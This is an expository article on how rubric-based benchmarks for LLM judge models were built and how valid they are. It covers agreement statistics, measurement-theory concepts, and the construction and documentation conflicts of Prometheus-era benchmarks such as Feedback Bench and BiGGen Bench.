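# Validity of rubric-based benchmarks for testing LLM judges

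## Judge models, score rubrics and what makes a test of them valid

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models, called response models. Companies and researchers use judge models to rank response models, select training data and decide whether an answer is good enough to send to a customer. They need judge models because most of what people ask chatbots for, such as a letter, an explanation or advice, has no single correct wording that a program could check, and because human graders are slow and expensive.

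Researchers usually test how far a particular judge deserves this trust with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and answers. Each answer has a gold score, which is the score the benchmark treats as correct. The closer a judge's scores are to the gold scores, the better its result. Many of these are adapted benchmarks, in which researchers took prompts collected for another purpose and added scoring instructions, model answers and gold scores. How much a high result justifies trust in the judge depends on where the prompts, instructions and gold scores came from, and on which statistic was used to measure agreement.

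### The parts of one item

An invented item shows the pieces.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Write a short note asking a neighbour to stop their dog barking at night. |
| Answer to be scored | "Your dog barks all night. Sort it out." |
| Criterion | Is the note polite enough to keep relations with the neighbour good? |
| Score 1 | Insults or threatens the neighbour |
| Score 2 | No insults, but curt or accusing |
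| Score 3 | Neutral, with no courtesy beyond the bare request |
| Score 4 | Courteous, apart from one phrase that could offend |
| Score 5 | Courteous throughout, and allows for the neighbour's side |
| Reference answer | "Hello, I'm at number 12. You may not know this, but your dog barks at night when you're out. Could we find a fix together?" |
| Gold score | 2 |

The criterion and its five descriptions make up the score rubric. This rubric is instance-specific because it fits only one prompt, whereas a rubric for "helpfulness" could be used for every prompt in a benchmark. A checklist rubric instead lists criteria for one prompt ("mentions the barking", "contains no accusation"), and the judge marks each as met or not met.

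The reference answer is a model answer that the judge sees, usually with the information that it deserves the top score. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) explains that the judge can then compare the answer it is scoring with the reference instead of working out a good answer itself. The gold score of 2 may come from a person or another model, or it may be an intended score, which is the score a generator had to aim for when it wrote the answer. In that case, someone asked a model for "a note that deserves a 2", and the 2 went into the benchmark without anyone checking whether the note deserved it.

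Scoring this note by itself is direct assessment. In a pairwise comparison the judge sees two notes and picks the better one. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, write direct assessment as a function

$$f(i, r, a, e) \rightarrow (v, s)$$

where the instruction *i*, the response *r*, the reference answer *a* and the rubric *e* go in, and written feedback *v* and a whole number *s* from 1 to 5 come out. Direct assessment is arguably the harder task, because the judge has no rival answer to hold the note against and must keep the scale steady from one item to the next.

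The same curt note would deserve a 5 if the criterion were brevity. A judge that scores by its general impression of quality will therefore give wrong scores on some rubrics, even if it judges general quality well.

### Ranking chatbots and testing judges

The same prompts can be used to rank response models or to test judges. To rank response models, a researcher collects new answers from each model, has one trusted judge score them all, and compares the averages. To test judges, the researcher fixes the answers and their gold scores in advance and has several judge models score those same answers. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models this way in *Judge's Verdict*, and they stress that the test measured how well the models judge, not how well they answer questions. Ranking response models assumes that the judge can be trusted, which is what a test of judges checks.

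The choice of statistic also matters because different errors affect the two purposes. A judge that scores every answer one point too low doesn't change the ranking of response models. But a company that used this judge to send out only answers scoring 4 or more would withhold answers that deserved a 4.

### Five ways to measure the match

Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's score and the gold score are identical. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

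$$r = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(\frac{x_k - m_x}{s_x}\right)\left(\frac{y_k - m_y}{s_y}\right)$$

Here *x* stands for the gold scores, *y* for the judge's scores and *n* for the number of answers, while *m* is the average of each set and *s* its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around that average. The result runs from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks in place of scores, so that only the order counts. The Kendall correlation takes every pair of answers, counts the pairs that judge and gold put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. (Tied scores are very common on a five-point scale, and variants of the Kendall formula adjust for them.)

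Cohen's kappa starts from exact agreement and removes the part that luck would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$. The expected agreement $p_e$ is the agreement that would result if the judge scores and gold scores each kept their own frequencies of 1s, 2s and so on but were independent of each other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

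Two imaginary judges score four answers whose gold scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5. Judge A scores every answer one point too low. Judge B scores the first two correctly and swaps the scores of the last two.

| | Judge A: 1, 2, 3, 4 | Judge B: 2, 3, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 50% |
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Kendall | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | 0.33 |

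Judge A has a perfect correlation but never gives the right score. Its kappa is below zero because it has no matches, whereas chance alone would produce a match about 19% of the time, since the two sets of scores share the values 2, 3 and 4. Four answers are far too few for a real test, but the effect does not go away with more of them. Of the 54 models that Han and colleagues tested, 36 reached a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the average of three human annotators. Only 27 of those 36 also had a kappa in line with or above the annotators' agreement with one another.

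Kappa has weaknesses too. Its plain form treats a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1 in place of a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores, which raises Judge A's kappa from −0.23 to 0.71. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses the weighted form for one of its scores for this reason.

Skewed labels can also make kappa low when raters agree on most items. Checklist rubrics tend to produce such labels, since most answers may meet most criteria. Suppose a judge and a person each mark 95 of 100 criteria as met and disagree on 10. They agree on 90%, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is about −0.05. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for skewed sets like this and reports raw agreement beside two statistics that are less sensitive to the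 skew.

Even exact agreement can depend on which pairs are counted. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts with human votes on pairs of answers. The best judge on MT-Bench had an exact agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, and the paper attributes the gap to chance agreement. But its exact agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie. If the two remaining verdicts were equally common, correcting for chance would lower 0.849 only to about 0.70. The ties probably explain much of the remaining gap.

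### Reliability and the kinds of validity

All these statistics compare a judge with gold scores. Measurement theory, which psychologists and other social scientists developed to measure unobservable qualities such as intelligence, also addresses what the scores mean. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought its vocabulary to computer science. A construct is the unobservable quality that someone wants to measure, such as the politeness of the note. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. The paper's example of an unreliable measurement is a statistical model of teacher effectiveness that gave one experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

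Judge models can be highly reliable in this sense and still be poor judges. A model that gave every note a 3 would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found a less extreme case in two widely available models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which almost always repeated their own verdicts (test-retest reliability above 0.95) but markedly favoured answers in a particular position. Repeating the same prompt cannot reveal this bias, so testers swap the two answers. The usual measure is the flip rate, which is the share of items whose score or verdict changes when something in the prompt changes.

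Some reliability figures reflect the answers being marked rather than the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed KR-20, a standard coefficient for how consistently the points of a checklist rank the answers. For the judge's verdicts KR-20 came to 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for the gold verdicts, which contain no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge needs either gold scores or deliberate changes to the prompt.

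Validity is about whether the score means what people take it to mean. Four kinds of it matter most for judge models:

- Content validity is how fully the measurement covers the construct. A politeness rubric that only counted occurrences of "please" would have little.
- Convergent validity is how far the scores correlate with other measurements of the same construct, provided that someone has already validated those.
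- Discriminant validity is how far scores for different qualities stay distinct from one another. If a judge's politeness scores and brevity scores rose and fell together over a hundred notes, it would probably be scoring something more general than either.
- Construct validity is the whole of which these are aspects: how far a score measures the quality that it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it comes in degrees and rests on argument, so no single number can establish it.

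They also list face validity, which means only that the scores look plausible. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats convergent and discriminant validity as the core of construct validity as the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl formulated it in 1955. Pairing them makes sense because a correlation with other measures is weak evidence if the scores correlate with everything.

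Jacobs and Wallach warn that convergent validity, the correlation of a measure with other measures of the same thing, can be misleading. Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS counts arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so its scores would likely correlate with those of any other program that does the same, and the correlation would give a false sense of security. The same problem may arise when a judge model is tested against gold scores from another language model, because the two models can share a fault.

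### How far the evidence for judge models goes

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply this vocabulary to judge models and argue that researchers adopted them too early. Their position paper draws on commonly cited work and reports no new measurements. They find four assumptions in that work: that judge models can stand in for human judgment, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap.

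The evidence for the first assumption is mostly convergent validity, meaning correlation with human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human scores often lack validation, because studies define their criteria loosely or not at all and give annotators vague instructions. Their main example is SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Its annotators saw five summaries at once and rated fluency from 1 to 5, and their instructions defined fluency as a quality of individual sentences. One later study of judge models used a three-point scale and its own definition. Another kept the definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", which properly means a speech disorder. A third gave no definition. All three studies checked their judges against SummEval's human ratings, even though the judges' instructions differed from the annotators'.

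Random error in human scores normally lowers a correlation, so a judge that still correlates well with them has arguably matched something stable in them. This inference doesn't always hold, as Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which uncertain human labels made the correlation look better than it was. Even when it does hold, we can't tell from the correlation whether the judge matched fluency or, say, length. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judge models mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

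Their narrower criticism, that the support amounts only to face validity, applies mainly to the explanations that judges write beside their scores. Earlier studies had checked whether these explanations were coherent or stable, but none had checked whether they gave the real reasons for the score. For example, a fluent explanation that cites an accusing tone makes a score of 2 look justified whether or not the tone affected it.

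Weak validation is common in benchmarks for language models generally. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Judge models did at least part of the scoring in 17.1%, so doubts about judges apply to those benchmarks too. Many benchmarks (42.6%) reused data from earlier ones. Bean and colleagues prefer new data. They recommend that researchers who adapt an existing dataset report its strengths and limitations, explain each change, and compare results on the old and new versions.

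### From a benchmark result to trust in a judge

Suppose a judge model's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the gold scores of an adapted benchmark, and a company therefore uses the model to score letters to customers against the company's own politeness rubric. The correlation justifies this use only if four things are true.

For the test to be valid, each rubric must fit its prompt, its five score descriptions must mark real differences in quality, and the reference answer must deserve its score of 5. If the reference note to the neighbour were curt, a judge that followed it faithfully would lose points for doing so.

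The gold scores must be correct. An intended score of 2 is wrong whenever the generator wrote a better note than it was told to. Chehbouni and colleagues raise doubts about scores from people, and scores from another model reflect that model's biases.

A benchmark for LLM judges is valid only if a high score depends on judging. Researchers can check this with a partial-input baseline, a simple predictor given only part of the input, for example the answers with their meaning removed. If the baseline also scores well, there is an easier way to do well on the benchmark than judging. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that predictors with access only to surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public sets of comparisons, where random guessing between two answers would reproduce about half.

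Finally, the result must carry over to new rubrics. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, point out that in measurement theory, validity belongs to an interpretation of scores in a particular context and is not a fixed property of the test. Yet researchers often treat a judge as permanently validated by earlier studies. To address this, the paper proposes a set of five documentation cards with 45 questions, including whether anyone has validated the criteria for the task at hand. Norman and colleagues' results suggest how much a change of setting can matter. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among their 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels mark objectively correct answers.

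## How chat benchmarks were given score rubrics and reference answers

The rubric-based tests that later studies reuse most come largely from one project. In 2023 Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus, a judge model meant to score answers against any rubric a user supplies. In the existing chat benchmarks, judges gave each answer one overall score, so to test Prometheus they added rubrics and reference answers to two of these benchmarks, Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench. They also used a third benchmark, FLASK, nearly unchanged, and had GPT-4 generate most of a fourth, Feedback Bench.

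### Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench

LMSYS, a group of students and academics at Berkeley and other universities, made the Vicuna Bench prompts in March 2023 to compare its new chatbot, Vicuna, with others. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team chose eight categories, such as role play, coding and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up), had GPT-4 write questions that weaker chatbots would struggle with, and kept ten per category. GPT-4 then rated the chatbots' answers out of 10. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and maths.

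*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench a few months later. The benchmark has 80 conversations in which the user asks a question and then a follow-up. One of its original grading prompts had room for a reference answer to each question. The prompt told the judge to compare the chatbot's answer with the reference, correct any mistakes and give a rating from 1 to 10.

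Kim and colleagues wrote a rubric by hand, with scores from 1 to 5, for each of the 160 prompts in the two benchmarks. They then gave GPT-4 each prompt with its rubric and used its output as the reference answer. For MT-Bench, they kept only the last turn to be answered and put the earlier conversation into the prompt. Four models (WizardLM-13B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-Chat-13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo) each answered the 80 prompts in each benchmark, giving 320 answers per benchmark.

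Two examples in the paper's appendix show how these additions changed the prompts. One is a puzzle, apparently from MT-Bench, in which a man stands facing a pole just after sunrise and its shadow falls to his right. In the last turn, the user asks which way he is facing. The answer is south, because the shadow points west. Under the rubric, the judge assesses whether the model processes the information logically, applies relevant knowledge and presents an "insightful conclusion". ChatGPT answered "east". GPT-4, acting as judge, noted that the right answer was south but still gave 3 out of 5, whereas Prometheus gave 1 but incorrectly explained that the man was facing west. The criterion doesn't specify how much credit a wrong answer can earn. If GPT-4's 3 was the gold score, a stricter judge would lose marks for a defensible reading of the rubric.

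The other example, apparently from Vicuna Bench, is a question about why someone might prefer a small local shop to a chain store even at higher prices. Its rubric requires a balanced view of the factors. Vicuna-13B gave six reasons to prefer the local shop, as the question asked. GPT-4 marked the answer down to a 4 because it left out the advantages of chain stores, which the reference answer had covered. GPT-4 was given the rubric when it wrote the reference, while the response models were apparently given only the prompt. This would make a ranking of response models unfair. It does less harm in a test of judges, since the judge only has to notice how the response differs from the reference, but the reference then gives the judge some guidance on how to interpret the rubric.

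"MT-Bench" now refers to at least three things: the original benchmark for ranking chatbots, the human votes on pairs of answers that Norman and colleagues used, and the version with 80 rubrics and 320 separately scored answers. The human votes record general preference without a rubric, so a judge's result on them can't substitute for a result on the rubric version.

### FLASK

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023) built *FLASK*, a benchmark with rubrics from the start. They collected 1,740 prompts from 122 existing datasets, including MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems). Where a dataset had no instructions, they wrote some, and they kept the dataset's own answer as the reference answer. Each of their 12 rubrics describes one skill, such as logical correctness, factuality or readability, and applies to every prompt that needs that skill. GPT-4 picked the three most important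 skills for each prompt. In a check on 200 prompts, human labellers accepted 95% of its choices.

For the 89 hardest prompts, Ye and colleagues also tried writing a separate rubric for each prompt. GPT-4 proposed up to five questions per prompt, and people removed duplicate and irrelevant ones. Ye and colleagues did not do this for the other prompts because of the extra cost.

Kim and colleagues reused 200 prompts from FLASK, which Ye and colleagues had drawn at random for a comparison with human judgment. Ten human labellers and GPT-4 scored answers from GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B, an early open model from Stanford. This set therefore has human scores for the whole set of prompts, unlike the adapted Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench.

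Later papers report about 2,000 responses for this part of FLASK, although four models answering 200 prompts produce only 800. They probably count each answer once for every skill it is scored on. Kim and colleagues count 76,500 responses by 15 models to about 1,700 FLASK prompts, which is three per answer. At that rate the 200 prompts should yield 2,400 responses, and none of the papers explains the missing 400. The 2,000 scores still come from at most 800 texts, so they are not 2,000 independent tests of a judge.

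FLASK's reference answers also took on a new role, because the judge prompt that Kim and colleagues use introduces the reference as an answer that gets a score of 5. The people who wrote an answer key for a maths dataset were not trying to be readable or insightful. If Kim and colleagues kept the dataset answers, a judge scoring readability might see a bare solution labelled as a 5.

### How the Feedback Collection was built

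Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus on the Feedback Collection, a set of 100,000 scored answers, and built Feedback Bench by the same procedure. Their appendix includes the prompts they gave GPT-4 and one complete item, about photosynthesis, whose answer has the label they use for Feedback Bench.

They began with 50 seed rubrics, which they wrote themselves. Each describes a quality that its author thought important in a language model's answers.

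Next, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand the 50 rubrics to 1,000. They gave it four randomly chosen seed rubrics and told it to write a new one that might be practical in some setting or industry. GPT-4 then paraphrased the new rubric, so that Prometheus would learn to recognise the same criterion in different wording. They repeated this cycle ten times. The criterion for the photosynthesis item is "Can the model's response be understood by a non-expert in the subject?" A score of 1 means that jargon makes the answer incomprehensible, 2 means some explanation but still heavy jargon, 3 means somewhat clear but possibly challenging, 4 allows a few complex terms, and 5 requires complete clarity.

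To show that the 1,000 rubrics were diverse, Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criteria using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and found little overlap. This is weak evidence. Two paraphrases of the same criterion could also have a low overlap, so the set may contain far fewer than 1,000 distinct criteria. Kim and colleagues use the same statistic as evidence that the "unseen" rubrics in Feedback Bench differ from those that Prometheus trained on.

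In the third step, GPT-4 wrote 20 prompts for each rubric, 20,000 in all, each with a reference answer that should earn a 5. Kim and colleagues started from the rubric because most criteria make no sense for most prompts. Their example is asking whether a maths solution is formal enough to send to one's boss. GPT-4 had to make the criterion central to the problem without mentioning the rubric. For the photosynthesis item, it asked for an explanation of the process that a middle school student could understand. The reference answer compares plants to little chefs, leaves to solar panels and roots to straws.

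Finally, GPT-4 wrote five answers to each prompt, one for each score from 1 to 5. Each time it received the prompt, the rubric, the reference answer and the score to aim for, and had to write both an answer that would get this score and feedback justifying it. The answer had to have as many sentences as the reference and avoid the rubric's keywords. The feedback had to announce the score in its last sentence, in a fixed phrase. Five answers to each of 20,000 prompts make 100,000, with exactly 20,000 for each score. (GPT-4 wrote two answers for a score of 5, because one served as the reference.)

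Kim and colleagues print an answer about photosynthesis that begins by calling it a biochemical reaction. The answer gives the chemical formulas of water, carbon dioxide, glucose and oxygen, and mentions chlorophyll and chloroplasts without explaining either. GPT-4's feedback includes the fixed phrase with a score of 3, so GPT-4 almost certainly wrote the answer to merit that score.

### Why Feedback Bench has intended scores

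This 3 is an intended score, like every gold score in Feedback Bench, because GPT-4 wrote the answer to fit it. For the adapted Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, GPT-4 scored answers that already existed. Kim and colleagues label the Feedback Bench scores "augmented" and the others "inferencing".

The photosynthesis answer is an example of a doubtful intended score. A 3 is reasonable, but so is a 2, since the answer explains a little and relies heavily on technical terms. GPT-4's feedback is not much help, because it contains praise for analogies, although the answer has none, and then a suggestion that a simple analogy would have been a better start.

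GPT-4 also broke the rule that the answer should have as many sentences as the reference. The answer has seven and the reference has about nineteen. This item may be unusual, since Kim and colleagues report that answers at each of the five scores averaged around 200 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). The rule also causes trouble for some criteria, such as brevity. A long-winded answer should get a low score for brevity, but GPT-4 had to give it as many sentences as the concise reference, so it could only make the sentences longer.

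Kim and colleagues checked the overlap between rubrics in the Feedback Collection, the length of answers, the variety of phrases, and whether the five score descriptions became steadily more positive from 1 to 5. None of these checks shows whether an answer written to earn a 2 actually deserves that score. In early experiments, they found that when GPT-4 generated every part of an item at once, the answers for different scores were very similar. Splitting the work into separate requests reduced the similarity, but the paper doesn't measure how well the final answers match their scores.

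Indirect evidence suggests that the answers don't always match their intended scores. When the same version of GPT-4 later scored the Feedback Bench answers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with the intended ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difference between writing an answer for a score and scoring an answer. The correlation alone doesn't show whether GPT-4 more often wrote answers that missed the intended score or misjudged them when scoring.

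The answers could have been checked when they were written. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, also asked a model for answers that would earn a particular score, but they had a second model compare each answer with the score description and started again if the two did not match. The second model can also be wrong, but its check gives some support for the score beyond the fact that the first model was asked for it.

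Intended scores have the advantages that they cost little and include as many 1s as 5s, unlike the scores of ordinary chatbot answers. Kim and colleagues found that scores in the rest of FLASK were "extremely skewed" towards 5, and had to discard more than half of them to get a balanced training set. An even spread lets researchers test whether a judge recognises bad answers at all. It also tends to raise correlations, because errors of a given size change the ranking less when the gold scores are far apart. A judge will therefore probably have a higher correlation on Feedback Bench than on natural answers, even if its errors are the same size on both.

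### From scores to pairs

Preference Bench turns Feedback Bench answers into pairwise comparisons. For *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues formed every possible pair from the five answers to each of 200 prompts, which gave ten pairs per prompt and 2,000 in total. The answer with the higher intended score counts as better. The judge sees the criterion but not its five score descriptions or a reference answer.

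Four of the ten pairs for each prompt have neighbouring scores, such as a 2 and a 3. A single miss by GPT-4 can make the gold verdict on such a pair wrong, whereas a 1 and a 5 would rarely end up in the wrong order. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of pair equally, which makes errors hard to interpret. A judge with 90% accuracy may have failed on a quarter of the neighbouring pairs, or the gold verdicts on those pairs may have been wrong.

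Kim and colleagues also made the Preference Collection, a set of 200,000 training pairs built in the same way, with comparisons written by a newer version of GPT-4. Five annotators read 200 of these comparisons and judged 99.5% consistent with the verdict and 98.5% suited to the criterion. This checked the explanations, but the annotators did not have to say whether the verdicts were right.

### Who wrote each part

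The table gives the sources of the five benchmarks. Its gold scores come from the papers that introduced or adapted each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Prompt | Rubric | Reference answer | Answers to be judged | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Bench, adapted | GPT-4; LMSYS chose among its questions | Kim and colleagues, one per prompt | GPT-4, from prompt and rubric | WizardLM-13B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-Chat-13B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4, after reading the answer |
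| MT-Bench, adapted | The MT-Bench team | Kim and colleagues, one per prompt | GPT-4, from prompt and rubric | The same four models | GPT-4, after reading the answer |
| FLASK, 200 prompts | Existing datasets, with some instructions by Ye and colleagues | Ye and colleagues, 12 shared; GPT-4 chose three per prompt | Existing datasets | GPT-3.5, Bard, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca | Ten people, and separately GPT-4 |
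| Feedback Bench | GPT-4 | GPT-4, from human seeds (accounts of the unseen rubrics conflict) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Intended score |
| Preference Bench | GPT-4 | As in Feedback Bench, criterion only | GPT-4, but withheld from the judge | GPT-4, in pairs | The higher of two intended scores |

GPT-4 contributed to every row of the table. It supplied nearly everything in Feedback Bench, so that benchmark will be easier for a judge that shares GPT-4's habits. Prometheus was also trained on 100,000 answers from the same procedure, which Kim and colleagues give as a reason it beat GPT-4 on this benchmark.

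Some judges also overlapped with the response models. Prometheus was trained from Llama-2-Chat, and the 13-billion-parameter model behind its larger version was also one of the four response models. That version's own starting model therefore supplied a quarter of the answers it judged in Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench. Kim and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a comparison judge, and it scored its own answers. Neither overlap shows that the judges were biased. Li and colleagues avoided the question by choosing judges that had not supplied any of the answers.

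### One benchmark name, several gold scorers

In 2023 the model-written gold scores all came from GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. For *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues replaced them on Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK with scores from GPT-4-1106, the November version, and from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. FLASK also kept its human scores. Feedback Bench kept its original scores because they were the scores GPT-4-0613 was meant to match when it wrote the responses.

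Li and colleagues changed the scorer again in 2025 because they considered the GPT-4 scores out of date. They had GPT-4.1 score each answer three times and took the majority score. They said they preferred GPT-4.1 because its scores correlated best with human scores on FLASK and BiGGen Bench, but on FLASK the old GPT-4 scores had a slightly higher Pearson correlation (0.686 against 0.682). They had no human scores for Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, so the case for GPT-4.1 on those benchmarks depends on results from other prompts.

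The choice of gold scorer can change the outcome. On the adapted MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smaller Prometheus were almost level in 2023, with Pearson correlations of 0.275 and 0.293. When GPT-4-1106 provided the gold scores, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 0.183 and Prometheus rose to 0.378. Both papers describe the same 80 prompts and 320 answers. Some of the change may be due to chance, because the judges' scores vary from run to run. But the two papers' figures measure agreement with different models, so a result on "MT-Bench" means little without the name and version of the gold scorer.

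### Conflicts in the documentation

Kim and colleagues give two accounts of the 50 unseen rubrics in Feedback Bench. A table in the 2023 paper lists them as "Hand Crafted", but according to the text they were made the same way as the training rubrics, which would mean that GPT-4 wrote them. The label may have something to do with the 50 hand-written seed rubrics, but those would hardly count as unseen, since GPT-4 used them as examples when it wrote the training rubrics. The photosynthesis rubric may be one of the unseen rubrics, so we can't say for certain whether a person or GPT-4 wrote it.

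The reported sizes of Feedback Bench also conflict. The 2023 paper describes two halves of 1,000 prompts each, one using the 1,000 training rubrics and the other using the 50 unseen ones. These numbers fit the paper's total of 1,222 rubrics, which is 1,000 + 50 + 80 + 80 + 12. A table in *Prometheus 2* lists 200 rubrics, 200 prompts and 1,000 scores, but the text mentions 1,000 rubrics for the same 200 prompts. The table is more plausible because each prompt in this procedure belongs to one rubric and has five answers. It also fits the 2,000 pairs in Preference Bench. But 200 rubrics match neither half of the 2023 version.

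On Feedback Bench, *Prometheus 2* reports Pearson correlations of 0.847 and 0.860 for the two original Prometheus models, which match their 2023 results on the unseen rubrics to three decimals. But their Spearman correlations changed, as did the Pearson correlations of the other judges that appear in both papers. Kim and colleagues may have carried over the two Pearson correlations for the Prometheus models from the older test set.

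Li and colleagues list Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench as having no reference answers, so they left both out of the part of their experiment that needed them. This contradicts both Prometheus papers. The first describes how GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, and the second lists them as present. Li and colleagues may have started from a release that lacked them. How they made their gold scores for these two benchmarks is also unclear, because the scoring prompt they describe includes a reference answer with a score of 5. Comparing their results with earlier ones would require knowing whether the judges and GPT-4.1 were given reference answers.

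Other conflicts are minor. Kim and colleagues credit the seed rubrics to "human annotators" on their project page, but report in their paper that each author wrote some. The Alpaca model in FLASK has 13 billion parameters according to Ye and colleagues and 7 billion according to *Prometheus 2*. Li and colleagues count 2,001 FLASK responses, while Kim and colleagues count 2,000.

### What a construction record can show

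*Eval Factsheets* (2025) proposes standardising this kind of documentation with a card for each evaluation, and fills one in for MT-Bench. The card lists the number of questions, the judge (GPT-4) and known limitations, such as the small question set and the judge's preference for certain styles. But it also mentions a continuous arena and Elo ratings, a way of ranking players from head-to-head results, which belong to Chatbot Arena, a separate project in the same paper as MT-Bench. The card describes MT-Bench as a way to evaluate chatbots, so it wouldn't help someone who found the name in a study of judges and wanted to know who wrote the rubrics.

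Each rubric in the adapted Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench applies to one prompt and four answers. Good results on these benchmarks can show that a judge handles many different rubrics well on average, but four answers are far too few to show whether it can handle any particular one. No answer in either set has gold scores on two different rubrics, so a judge that ignored the criterion and scored general quality would never have to score the same answer differently under different rubrics. FLASK scores each answer on several skills, which allows a direct comparison, but only for 12 broad criteria.

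A record of which model produced the reference answers and gold scores also shows where to look for shared errors. If GPT-4 wrote a reference answer with a mistake in it, GPT-4 may well overlook the mistake when scoring, and another judge that noticed it would lose marks. Items where one model did both jobs are therefore worth checking, but the record doesn't show how many are wrong.

We also can't tell from the record whether the rubrics and reference answers are any good. A "hand-crafted" rubric was written by a person, but its five descriptions may not mark real steps in quality, and other people may not apply them in the same way. We know nearly everything about how the photosynthesis answer was produced, including the wording of the request, but deciding whether it deserves a 2 or a 3 still requires someone who knows what a middle school student can follow.

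## Rubrics written and checked by experts

Agreement statistics don't measure a rubric's content validity, which is whether it contains the right criteria. If a rubric required footnotes in a personal letter, a judge and a human rater who both followed it would still agree perfectly. Researchers therefore rely on subject experts to write rubrics or check them for faults.

### How the BiGGen Bench team wrote and reviewed its rubrics

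*The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark first released in 2024. Its 765 items cover 77 tasks in nine areas, such as planning, safety and theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want). Each item has its own rubric and reference answer, in the format of the Prometheus benchmarks. In one item, a user who wears size 230 in most sneakers plans to order dress shoes in the same size. The criterion is whether the answer explains that sizes vary by brand and style, so dress shoes in that size may not fit the same way. With a general rubric for helpfulness, the judge would have to notice the user's mistake by itself.

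Eighteen coauthors wrote the first items by hand, five for each task, and ten native speakers of languages such as Korean and Bengali wrote the multilingual ones. The first author edited the items and dropped 23 tasks, mostly because their items were confusing or too easy, which left 385 items. The team then doubled the set with GPT-4, which received the handwritten items for a task as examples and wrote five candidates for each new item. The team kept the least similar candidate. GPT-4 therefore wrote about half of the rubrics, with human corrections.

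Next, the coauthors reviewed items they had not written. Two people checked whether each item fitted its task, how difficult it was, and whether its reference answer and rubric were good enough. The team deleted an item if both reviewers rejected it, and revised it if only one did. They deleted five of the 770 items.

This may mean the items were good or the reviewers were lenient. Reviewers could only mark a rubric "Good" or "Bad", and they were judging colleagues' work on a joint project. Such a review should catch slips, but it is less likely to catch an assumption the whole team shares. The reported workload also seems inconsistent. Eighteen reviewers with 50 items each would complete 900 reviews, but reviewing 770 items twice takes 1,540. The 50 may be a figure per area, since each reviewer covered two areas.

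### Agreement between judges and human raters on BiGGen Bench

Kim and colleagues also collected human scores for answers from four response models. They recruited 102 crowd workers and admitted 27 of them after a test (29 elsewhere in the paper). For the multilingual items, the native speakers scored six models' answers to the items they had written. The table gives the Pearson correlation of three judges' scores with these human scores. Its first column gives Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among any number of raters, which the team reports only for the admission test.

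| Area | Agreement among raters | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Prometheus 2 (8x7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding (keeping to the given context) | 0.592 | 0.718 | 0.694 | 0.526 |
| Reasoning | 0.636 | 0.695 | 0.588 | 0.517 |
| Safety | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.634 | 0.516 |
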